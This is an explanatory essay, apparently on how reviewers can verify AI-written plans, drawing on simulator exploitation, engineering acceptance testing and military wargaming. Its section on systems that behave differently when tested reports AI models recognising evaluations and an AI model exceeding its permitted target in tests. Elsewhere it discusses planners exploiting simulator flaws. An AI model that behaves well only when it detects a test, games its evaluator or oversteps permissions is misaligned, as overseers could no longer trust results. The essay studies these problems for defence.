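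The proof sounds more alarming than it is, because the reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, and nothing guarantees that a planner will find it. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Suppose each step of a plan earns a score between 0 and 1, the simulator's error per step is at most δ in total variation, and the reviewer can tolerate a reversal of size ε. Large reversals can't happen if

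planning horizon < √(ε / δ)

where the horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead that count towards the score. With an error of 0.005 and a tolerance of 1, which is the most that a single step can earn, the safe horizon is about 14 steps. Making the simulator four times as accurate only doubles it.

The proof that exploitation is inevitable doesn't apply to a short list of fixed plans. A reviewer comparing five written plans may well have a simulator that ranks them all correctly. But the paper found no general condition that guarantees this, so the reviewer would have to check.

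### What can a reviewer do about it?

The most direct remedy is to keep a second simulator that the planner never uses. The planner can search without limit in its own simulator, and the reviewer then uses the second one to score only the plan that the planner submits. A plan that depends on a memory overflow in one simulator will probably fail in another that handles large numbers differently.

A second simulator helps less the more its errors resemble the first's. In the example with 1,000 equally good plans, the winner's score was 3.2 points too high in the first simulator. In the second, it will be too high by 3.2 times the correlation between their errors, which is 1.6 points if the correlation is 0.5 and zero if the errors are unrelated. Two grid simulators that both use the DC approximation would always give the same voltages, and neither would be useful for checking them.

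Reviewers can also run several simulators and check where they disagree. Suppose three simulators each give plan A a 2% chance of causing a blackout. For plan B, two give zero and one gives 4.5%. B has the lower average, 1.5%, but its good result may depend on a flaw that two of the simulators share. A common approach is to penalize disagreement, for example by adding the standard deviation of the three forecasts to their average. A then stays at 2% and B rises to about 3.6%. MOReL, a stricter method from 2020, ends the run whenever a plan enters a poorly understood situation, so a planner gains nothing by going there.

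These penalties also count against good plans that are unusual, and every plan is unusual in a record heat wave. They can also miss bad plans when all the simulators were trained on the same records and make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. For example, a penalty for disagreement would not have caught the fault in the model of carbon atoms if every available model had left out the same rule.

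Reviewers can look for exploits before a planner finds them. Feldt's carrier experiment helped start a branch of software engineering that uses search algorithms to find bugs. A grid operator could likewise search for switching plans that score impossibly well, have an engineer examine the top 20, and fix the simulator errors they reveal. *RENEW* (2026) proposes repairing exploited world models by training them on preferences. The carbon atoms example suggests that one round of repairs will rarely be enough.

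It also helps to be suspicious of surprisingly good results. Feldt investigated his simulator because its results were too good and came too soon. If a plan beats every earlier one by a wide margin, someone who knows the real system should be able to explain why it works before anyone carries it out.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

A planner can exploit a simulator while writing a plan. An agent that makes its own decisions could also recognise that it is in a simulator and behave better there than elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates these problems. It studies agents that exploit how a test works, but not whether they act differently because they know it is a test.

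Exploiting a simulator's errors requires neither intelligence nor intent. Lehman and colleagues report that one of them, Charles Ofria, wanted to stop a population of self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then started to rise again. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test environment's inputs, so they always passed. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but some programs still passed by chance because they used their speed-up only part of the time. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each family of programs copied itself in the normal environment.

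Volkswagen did the same thing on purpose. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen engineers designed software that could tell whether a car was going through the standard American emissions test or driving on a road. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 diesel vehicles were sold with such software in the United States. Their full emissions controls ran only during tests, so the tests measured laboratory emissions correctly but missed that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software.

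Today's AI models often recognise tests. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested. Later that month, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of simulated scenarios that tempted models to commit serious crimes. Anthropic explained why in a passage of its report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and had probably noticed in other cases without saying so, so the company did not trust the results to show what it would do in a real situation.

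Newer models also recognize tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Mythos 5, a stronger model, Anthropic describes the rates of test recognition as "significant, and not always verbalized", so a reviewer can't always detect it by reading the model's reasoning.

OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It advised readers to consider the results together with its findings on whether models recognize tests.

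A model might recognise that a scenario is artificial and still act as it would outside a test, and these reports don't show how much of the good behaviour would disappear outside one. Investigators could measure that difference in Volkswagen's cars by testing them on a road. The comparison is harder for an AI agent because the emergencies that matter most are rare, and researchers don't want to cause one as an experiment.

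This problem threatens tests of an adaptive agent much more than tests of a fixed plan. A list of switching commands doesn't observe anything, so it is the same in the simulator and in the control room. If a planner wrote a branch that applied only under test conditions, the reviewer could read it. An adaptive agent reacts to its surroundings, which differ in many small ways between the simulator and the real world. Its decision rule may be spread across billions of numbers that no reviewer can read.

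Suppose an agent would cause a blackout in 5% of real emergencies but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it never recognises a test, its chance of getting through 300 simulated emergencies without a blackout is about one in five million. If it recognises nine tests in ten, that chance is 22%. If it recognises all of them, it will pass every time, and adding more runs won't reveal the problem.

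More realistic tests are harder for an agent to recognize. A reviewer can replay real control-room records instead of inventing data, and can mix tests into ordinary work. But Ofria's programs still got past a test whose inputs matched their normal environment, and he had to measure what they did outside the test. For an agent on a power grid, the equivalent is to compare its routine decisions in live operation with those it made in the simulator, and to withdraw its authority to act alone if they differ.

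## What has engineering acceptance testing shown?

Buyers of power stations, aircraft and weapons have much the same problem as the reviewer, because the maker knows the product best and also wants it approved. They usually handle this with *acceptance testing*, in which the contract lists what the product must do and the buyer accepts it only after tests confirm each item, whatever the maker says.

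Suppose the grid operator buys a new control system for its gas plant. Before the maker ships it, the operator's engineers visit the factory for a factory acceptance test. They connect the system to a simulated turbine and watch it start up, shut down and respond to faults. After installation, they repeat the important parts in a site acceptance test, with the real turbine, wiring and fuel. Only the site test can reveal that an electrician wired a sensor backwards during installation.

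Before acceptance testing, the maker runs its own tests, mainly to find faults while they are easy to fix. Page reports in *Methodology Evaluation* that, in four NASA software projects from around 1980, correcting an average error took four to six times as much work after acceptance testing began as before.

A product can meet every requirement in its contract and still be hard to use. In an *operational test*, its intended users try it in realistic conditions. For American weapons, an office independent of the maker oversees the test. The aim is to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group POGO. For the gas plant, the night shift might have to start the turbine during a drill while a dozen alarms sound.

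### Starliner and the missing full-length test

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station without a crew. The capsule set its clock from its rocket before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reports that the clock was wrong by 11 hours. After leaving the rocket, Starliner therefore acted as if it were at a different point in the mission and did not perform the right manoeuvres. NASA called off the docking.

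Boeing and NASA then reviewed the software for the rest of the flight and found another error. It could have caused a collision when the capsule separated from its service module, the section it discards before returning to Earth. According to NASA, the engineers corrected it in time.

Boeing had tested Starliner's software extensively, but never in a single run from launch to docking. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (Weitering, 2020) quotes the programme's manager, John Mulholland, who said such a run would take more than 25 hours of computer time. His team had thought it more logical to test the mission in "chunks". Mulholland denied that anyone had taken shortcuts, but acknowledged that the longer test could have helped to find the errors.

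Testing in chunks can hide an error of this kind because somebody has to supply the starting state for each test. If a test of the manoeuvres after launch begins with the correct time on the clock, the manoeuvres will work in the test. Similarly, a reviewer who simulates each hour of the heat-wave plan separately might start the 17:00 run with a full battery, although an earlier step had drained it. A single run from 14:00 to 20:00 would include the empty battery.

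A joint NASA and Boeing team drew up 61 actions to address the software errors. These included end-to-end tests using emulators (programs that stand in for the spacecraft's hardware) that were "similar enough to the actual flight system" to uncover problems. SpaceNews reports that the team later added 19 recommendations about a separate radio fault. Engadget highlights the requirement for an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much of the real flight hardware as possible. Boeing rehearsed the full mission before the next test flight, and SciTechDaily reports that it planned to do the same before every later flight.

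NASA also found fault with its own role as the buyer. It decided to review whether Boeing's test set-ups were adequate, audit the scripts that ran the tests, and station its own staff with Boeing's software team. Before these changes, NASA was in the same position as a reviewer who accepts a planner's test results without examining how the planner ran the tests.

The new rehearsals covered software, but Starliner's next serious problem was in its hardware. In 2024, propulsion problems on its first flight with astronauts extended a planned 8-to-14-day mission to 93 days, and NASA brought the capsule home without its crew. Investigators found hardware failures and gaps in the work to qualify the spacecraft for flight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

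### What the 737 MAX simulator left out

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the oncoming air. Software called MCAS then adjusted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement with their switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

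Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. It rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and that rating determined how strict the safety requirements would be. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigator, lists four assumptions that Boeing used in the assessment:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
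- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that approved the aircraft.

Boeing also had pilots experience the hazard in a flight simulator. To create it, the engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it, without simulating a faulty sensor. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to assess how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause. The pilots in the simulator felt the force on the control column, saw a wheel turning beside them, and saw the nose drop, so they had one clear problem to solve. On the real flights, the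 crews had several problems at once, because the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air aircraft in the first crash had also had the fault on its previous flight. The crew on that flight noticed the pattern after several movements, switched off the automatic system and landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes before the aircraft crashed. In the second crash, the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the system off, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest the system was on again shortly before the crash.

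The NTSB was working from preliminary findings and noted that design, training and experience all affect how pilots respond. It recommended that manufacturers assess such hazards together with every alert that could accompany them, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. As early as 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

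Independent evaluation alone might not have helped here. The FAA reviewed Boeing's assessment, but FAA guidance permitted the assumptions Boeing made, and another laboratory following that guidance could well have run the same test.

The heat-wave plan depends on a similar assumption. After North fails, East can carry its overload for 15 minutes and the gas plant needs 10 to reach full output, so the control room has five minutes to notice the failure and start the plant. A reviewer can delete North from the network model and calculate the load on East, much as Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser. But if a wildfire brings down North, it may also cut communications and fill the screens with alarms. The reviewer could test whether five minutes is enough by running a drill with real operators and all the alarms a fire would set off.

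### How many defects do independent checkers find?

NASA pays separate teams to examine the software for its most important missions, a practice it calls *independent verification and validation* (IV&V). It began doing this for the Space Shuttle in 1988, two years after the Challenger accident. Hunt (2012), in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*, recounts that the agency-wide programme followed in 1993, on the recommendation of the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the accident.

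NASA gave the job of checking the Shuttle's software to a different company from the developer, with its own budget. The checkers rarely ran the software. They read the requirements and the code, judged whether the developer's tests covered enough, and concentrated on the most dangerous parts of a flight, such as ascent and descent. They also had to sign off on the software before each mission.

Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, analysed the 777 issues that the checkers had raised by mid-1999. Most were minor, such as typing errors in documents. Of the 164 most serious, 80 led to proposed changes to the software, and 13 of those concerned faults that could have endangered a mission. The checkers found five of the 13 after the developer had released the software to NASA. The other 84 needed no change to the software, often because the code was right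 but its description was unclear, or because the developer only had to explain or repeat a test.

Nine errors of the most severe kind flew on Shuttle missions before the checks began. Afterwards only one did, in code that never ran. The checks may not account for all of the drop, because NASA may have improved its software work in other ways after Challenger, and people had had more time to find errors in the older software.

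The checks cost $3 million to $3.5 million a year in the late 1990s, about 3% of the budget for software development and assurance. If NASA had spent that much every year from 1988, each of the 80 changes would have cost roughly $450,000 to find, and each of the 13 mission-threatening faults about $2.8 million. Finding a typing error at that price is expensive, but even $2.8 million is very little compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew.

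An earlier experiment was much less encouraging. NASA's Goddard centre added independent checking teams to two projects building ground software for satellites, and Page compared these projects with two earlier ones that had no such teams. Requirements errors fell by 84% to 90% as a share of all recorded errors. But once in use, the software had more errors per thousand lines than the average for such projects, and the two projects cost about 85% more than the earlier two. The checkers also created extra disputes for managers to settle.

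Four projects are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Page says the teams made many mistakes because the method was new to them. He expected independent checks to be worthwhile on larger projects, and on smaller ones that produced flight software. The Shuttle results are consistent with that expectation, since the Shuttle's software was large and an error could kill the crew.

NASA reported in 2006 that IV&V returned $83 for every dollar spent, a total of $1.6 billion from $19 million. *Rocket science and big money*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, traces the figure to an assumption that serious faults would have gone unnoticed until the software was in use, when NASA believed fixing a requirements error costs 200 times as much. The critique calculates that if the developers had caught each fault in the next stage of their work, the same method would give a return of less than three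 to one. The method also starts from the number of issues and doesn't measure what they cost to fix. Zelkowitz and Rus cite earlier research that put the return on similar NASA software between 1.3 and 1.8.

Even so, NASA couldn't afford checks for every project it thought needed them. In fiscal year 2014, it selected 17 projects but had money for only 13, leaving the others to accept the risk or reduce it some other way. NASA's inspector general blamed part of the shortage on the cost of running a building in West Virginia. According to SpaceRef's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, NASA had spent more than $82 million over 20 years on the building, which it didn't own and had no legal obligation to maintain.

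### The Pentagon's test office

The US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. American soldiers' M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed embarrassingly in tests. Congress was also concerned that the armed services were not testing weapons properly and not telling it what it needed to know (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The office oversees operational tests and reports the results to Congress. In 1986, after unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley armoured vehicle would survive an attack, Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing too.

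In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. In his memo, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly, and he estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. But Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a new missile-defence system.

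The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Testing* in June 2026. The report concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list in 2025. The remaining staff told the auditors they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

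Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the list had shrunk from 265 programmes the year before. Some programmes came off it for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. Its staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests required by law. Staffing had partly recovered, to 45 positions.

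GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. That isn't very reassuring, since an office with too few experts may miss such faults. Much of GAO's evidence came from the office's employees, who had reasons to object to losing colleagues but were also best placed to describe the effects. The public can also see less of its work, because the office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

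Hegseth had a serious argument for speed. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait years for a better weapon are in danger during the wait, just as a city is in danger if its control room spends the afternoon reviewing a plan to prevent a blackout. But deciding how much testing to give up requires comparing the harm from delay with the harm from faults the tests would have caught, and GAO measured neither.

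### What carries over to an AI's plan?

NASA's approach to checking is probably the easiest to copy, because a reviewer with no simulator can still have someone read the plan's requirements and examine any tests the planner ran. On the Shuttle, this kind of reading found mission-threatening faults that the developer had missed. Roughly half of the serious issues required no change to the software, so a reviewer would need to allow time for many warnings that lead to no change in the plan.

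Time is one of the main differences. A Shuttle release took up to 28 months to build, and another year could pass before it first flew. The control room may have only a few hours between receiving the heat-wave plan and 14:00, when it has to disconnect West. The Shuttle's checkers also already knew most of the code, because an average release changed only about a tenth of it, whereas a planner can produce an entirely new plan every afternoon.

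Acceptance tests also compare a product with requirements that both sides agreed in advance, and engineers can repeat them as often as necessary. If the gas plant fails to start in two of 100 trials, the operator has measured a failure rate of about 2%, and the maker can repair the fault and try again. The heat-wave plan may run only once, in weather that won't recur exactly, and nobody can return the city to its 14:00 state if the plan goes wrong. A pass rule written in advance can replace the agreed requirements, but the reviewer can repeat trials of the whole plan only in a simulator, without the site test that normally follows a factory test.

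Parts of a plan can be tested on site. On a cool night before the heat wave, the operator could disconnect West for ten minutes, start the gas plant, and compare the voltage in the southern suburbs with the model's prediction. This wouldn't reproduce a demand of 3,000 MW, but it would test the commands, the breakers and the plant's start-up time, and the operator could reverse it if anything looked wrong. Some plans have no part that anyone can test harmlessly. For example, a government can't safely announce a bank's closure, even for ten minutes, to test how customers would react.

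An adaptive agent that will run the grid all summer is much more like a product. The operator can test it in the developer's sandbox, then with the operator's own digital twin, and then in drills with control-room staff, repeating each test after every repair. If the developer updates the underlying model in July, the agent becomes a different product and the operator needs to test it again.

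## What has military wargaming shown?

A military plan has to work against an enemy who is trying to make it fail, so armed forces test plans in games where somebody plays the enemy.

### How does a wargame test a plan?

Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, limits the term "wargame" to exercises without real forces. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* quotes his definition.

A wargame differs from the simulations of the heat-wave plan because it has an opponent. The simulations drew failures at random and could easily miss a rare one, but a saboteur who knew that a rare failure would black out the city would choose it every time.

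By convention, Blue is the side whose plan is being tested and Red is its opponent. A control group, or white cell, sets the scenario, decides what each side can see and rules on the results.

The US Army War College runs a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which three of its staff describe in War Room, the college's online journal. Each turn begins with an intelligence report and orders from higher headquarters. The teams have an hour to submit a plan for gathering intelligence, which the instructors use to decide which enemy units to reveal. Each team then briefs the instructors on its plan for the turn and hands in a written version and a map of its moves. The instructors work out what happens where the two plans collide, update the map and explain the results. The game ends with a review of all the turns.

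Officers have argued for two centuries about *adjudication*, which means deciding the result of a move. In the early 1800s, a Prussian lieutenant named von Reisswitz presented his army's chief of staff with Kriegsspiel, a game that relied on detailed rules. Many officers found the rules a burden, so others developed a "free" version in which an experienced umpire decided the results. Some then complained that they had nobody who knew how to umpire properly.

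Fixed rules treat both sides alike, and anyone can read them beforehand, but they cover only the moves their writers foresaw. An umpire can handle a surprise, but the umpire's beliefs determine what works. Suppose the grid operator games the heat wave, and Blue asks a neighbouring grid for 200 MW at 17:30. Under a fixed rule, neighbours might grant such requests nine times in ten. An umpire who has worked in the neighbour's control room might rule that nobody there would give up power on the hottest day of the year. That umpire may well be right, but another could rule differently.

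The Army War College now uses language models to help its umpires. The instructors uploaded both teams' plans, and the model identified where they clashed and recommended an outcome. In the first trial, they gave the model no criteria, so it chose its own, including how each side balanced risk against decisiveness. For large battles, the instructors decided the outcome and the model estimated the losses, such as 70% of two Chinese amphibious brigades in a failed landing. The instructors also corrected things the model had made up. They changed some outcomes to make students deal with a particular problem, which is reasonable in a teaching game but would spoil a test of a plan.

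Military staffs also routinely wargame their own plans. According to GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), the Pentagon's joint planning guidance calls for staffs to wargame each candidate plan, or *course of action*. Typically, the officers who wrote the plan talk through it as a series of actions, enemy reactions and counteractions. Someone from the same staff, often an intelligence officer, plays the enemy.

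This is quick, and it can reveal that a plan needs the same unit in two places at once. But the people who wrote the plan, or their close colleagues, also choose the enemy's moves and make the rulings. The method is closer to asking the planner than to testing the plan independently, because an enemy who shares the planners' assumptions will rarely do something they didn't foresee.

### What can a game show?

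The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, argued that even the most rigorous person can't list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of some of those things. Wargamers mostly claim that games expose options and assumptions this way, and are wary of claiming more. Officials across the Pentagon told GAO that wargames do not predict outcomes and that nobody should use a single game to justify a major decision.

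If a plan survives one game, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 95%, so the success rules out almost nothing. A defeat can be more useful because it gives the planners a sequence of moves to examine. They may conclude that the sequence was impossible, or they may have to change the plan.

The result also depends on who plays. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) lists factors that vary from game to game, including the players' backgrounds, their state of mind on the day and the umpires. It also notes that games push players towards action more strongly than real life does. Becca Wasser, who runs a wargaming group at a Washington think tank, says in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that two participants in the same game may learn different lessons from it. She therefore recommends always combining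 games with other research.

Official guidance is less cautious. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted by GAO, credits wargames and experiments with providing "objective substantiation" and an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions", though it refers to the combined results of several games. *Six Rules for Wargaming*, by Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, accepts that a series of games can discredit a bad idea but would ban the word "validation" until the war is won.

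### Did a game predict the Japanese defeat at Midway?

In the most famous story about wargaming, an admiral reversed a ruling he didn't like. From 1 to 4 May 1942, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku held a game aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse capturing Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game and was its chief umpire.

According to reports retold in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the American player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese aircraft carriers. An umpire rolled dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink both *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which left *Akagi* afloat but still sank *Kaga*. *Kaga* then reappeared in a later game about attacking New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, American aircraft surprised the real carriers and destroyed *Akagi*,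 *Kaga* and a third carrier on the first day of the battle.

No records of the game survive, and the story comes from a single witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and attended all four days. In 1951 he co-wrote a book for Japanese readers that criticized the navy's leaders, including Ugaki. Historians have since found serious errors in his accounts of the war. He wrote that Japanese planes were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that the planes were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*.

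Rob Doane, the museum's curator, argues that the reversal was sound even if Fuchida described it accurately. The bombers in the game flew from land. In the real battle, dive bombers did the damage to the carriers. B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and hit nothing, because bombs dropped from high altitude rarely struck a fast-moving ship.

But Ugaki couldn't have known in May how the B-17s would perform in June. He also reportedly believed that the Americans would not be so aggressive, which the battle proved wrong. Even if his ruling was right about the bombers, it may have hidden a weakness in the plan. The important question was what would happen if any American aircraft caught the carriers unprepared. An umpire with no stake in the plan could have thrown out the nine hits and still asked the players to continue with two carriers gone.

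If Fuchida told the truth, the game and its sponsor both failed, because the rules overrated high-altitude bombing and the man who corrected them was also chief of staff to the admiral whose plan was under test. If Fuchida invented the reversal, Midway offers no evidence about overruling umpires. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who wrote a history of the battle, dismiss the whole game as "four days of scripted silliness", but there is no second eyewitness account to check their judgment against.

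### What happened in Millennium Challenge?

The evidence is much better for Millennium Challenge 2002, although people still disagree about the most famous part. US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise in July and August 2002 to test "rapid decisive operations", its own concept for winning quickly with better information and technology. The exercise cost $250 million, involved 13,500 service members and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest history.

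Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and represented American forces in 2007. Red had 90 people and represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who doubted the new concepts, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, promised "free play" and said that Red could win.

Blue opened with an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives charged the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said it was over in five or ten minutes.

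Kernan had the ships refloated. Troops at several American bases were waiting to carry out a live landing and were available for only 36 hours. The control group then forbade Red to shoot at the aircraft carrying those troops and told it to place its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper stepped down and became an adviser.

Van Riper recorded many other constraints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. According to the report, the night rules for 29 July allowed Blue's land forces, but not Red's, to start a fight. The control group turned down one proposed attack on an aircraft because the program tracking Blue's deployment was running on a computer with little spare memory, and nobody could stop or change the run. It refused to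 let Red use chemical weapons, first because that didn't fit the character Van Riper was playing, and later because Blue's response would have involved information too secret for the exercise.

Near the end, Blue couldn't gather enough force to attack all four islands Red held. The control group told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to locate Red's commander in the simulation, so the organisers scripted his whereabouts each day until his planned death on 9 August.

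Joint Forces Command's own final report largely confirms this. In a passage Zenko quotes, it states that the organisers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. Yet senior officers had told the press soon afterwards that the exercise validated every major concept.

### Did Red really sink the fleet?

The scripting is well documented, but the loss of the 19 ships is harder to assess. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a naval history blog post, collects three conflicting explanations. In the first, Van Riper exploited a real weakness, helped by the exercise's artificial starting conditions.

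The second explanation is that the software was at fault. The organisers had linked 42 simulation programs. The blog cites generals who took part as saying that the model of the ships' defences kept targeting airliners, so somebody switched it off. The live exercise also confined the real ships to a small area near the coast. When the simulation copied their positions, it put the fleet much closer to Red's missiles than a commander would have taken it in a war. In the third version, from a naval analyst, Van Riper cheated by inventing forces. The blogger is scornful of Van Riper but admits to having no way to tell which account is true.

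In his report, Van Riper acknowledged a narrower software fault, which kept some of Blue's missiles from shooting down enemy missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years of experience had judged the damage from the simulated hits. When he removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the fleet lost only one fewer ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

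Both sides had reasons to favour their own version. Van Riper wanted to discredit the concepts, and the generals had just told the public that the exercise was a success. According to Naval Gazing, the 752-page official report doesn't list the software faults as the cause of the losses. That omission is strange if the defences were off, since this would have been the command's best excuse.

The artificial starting conditions also helped both sides. The organisers let Blue's ships enter the Gulf before the exercise began, and Van Riper complained that he couldn't attack them on the way in. But their early entry meant that part of the fleet was already in the Gulf when he was ready to strike.

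Even if the simulator exaggerated the ship losses, the game was useful because the attack exposed an option that Blue had not prepared for. Bell called it "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson", and set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands.

Kernan also had a good reason to restart, because sending thousands of troops home would have wasted the live exercise. A restart need not spoil a test if the organisers keep the first result and analyse the second run separately. Anderson and Dilegge, who both worked on red teams connected with the exercise, report in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the control group promised to do this but did not. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the official report rated the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

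The sponsor's real override came later, when it scripted Red's moves and still treated the outcome as evidence for its concepts. Beating an opponent who has orders to lose doesn't test a plan. Anderson and Dilegge blame Joint Forces Command's decision to let the people who had developed the concepts oversee all the teams and analyse the results. They write that the command had also dismissed independent analysts who had recommended scrapping the concepts after smaller trials.

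### GAO's review of Pentagon wargaming

Two decades later, some of the same pressures remained. For its 2023 review, GAO interviewed wargamers across the Pentagon and observed games run by the Army and the Navy. It found ten sets of quality guidelines in use that shared 13 principles, so the wargamers largely agreed on good practice. But no single office oversaw all the games.

Officials told GAO that wargames can be designed to reach a foregone conclusion. Some of the Pentagon's wargaming teams may lack independence from the officials who request the games, and outside contractors have a financial reason to please those officials. Staff at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps' wargaming centre said they could resist such pressure because they don't report to the sponsors of their games.

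Another problem was that outside organisations often couldn't obtain classified data on the weapons in their scenarios. In one game, a research centre didn't know about certain underwater capabilities, so it couldn't adjudicate the players' moves properly.

Many results also disappeared. The Pentagon created a central store of wargame reports in 2015, but most organisations didn't have to contribute, and several officials who worked on wargames had never heard of it. This makes a single game even less informative, because it is hard to compare with earlier games on the same subject. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's ten recommendations.

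GAO's evidence on bias came mainly from interviews, in which people tend to be more candid about other organisations than about their own. GAO didn't measure how often sponsors had distorted results.

### Plans written by AI

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which AI tools helped staff make decisions in simulated battles. In the second, DASH-2, the tools had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate.

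Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme that ran the experiment, said that not all the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong type of sensor for the weather. He added that the developers had only two weeks to build the tools. The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as people. In one case, adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude and Henley could both be right, since people also write plans that don't work.

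Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output, and a one-minute check would probably miss a badly chosen sensor. At that speed, either software has to do most of the checking or people have to decide which plans to ignore.

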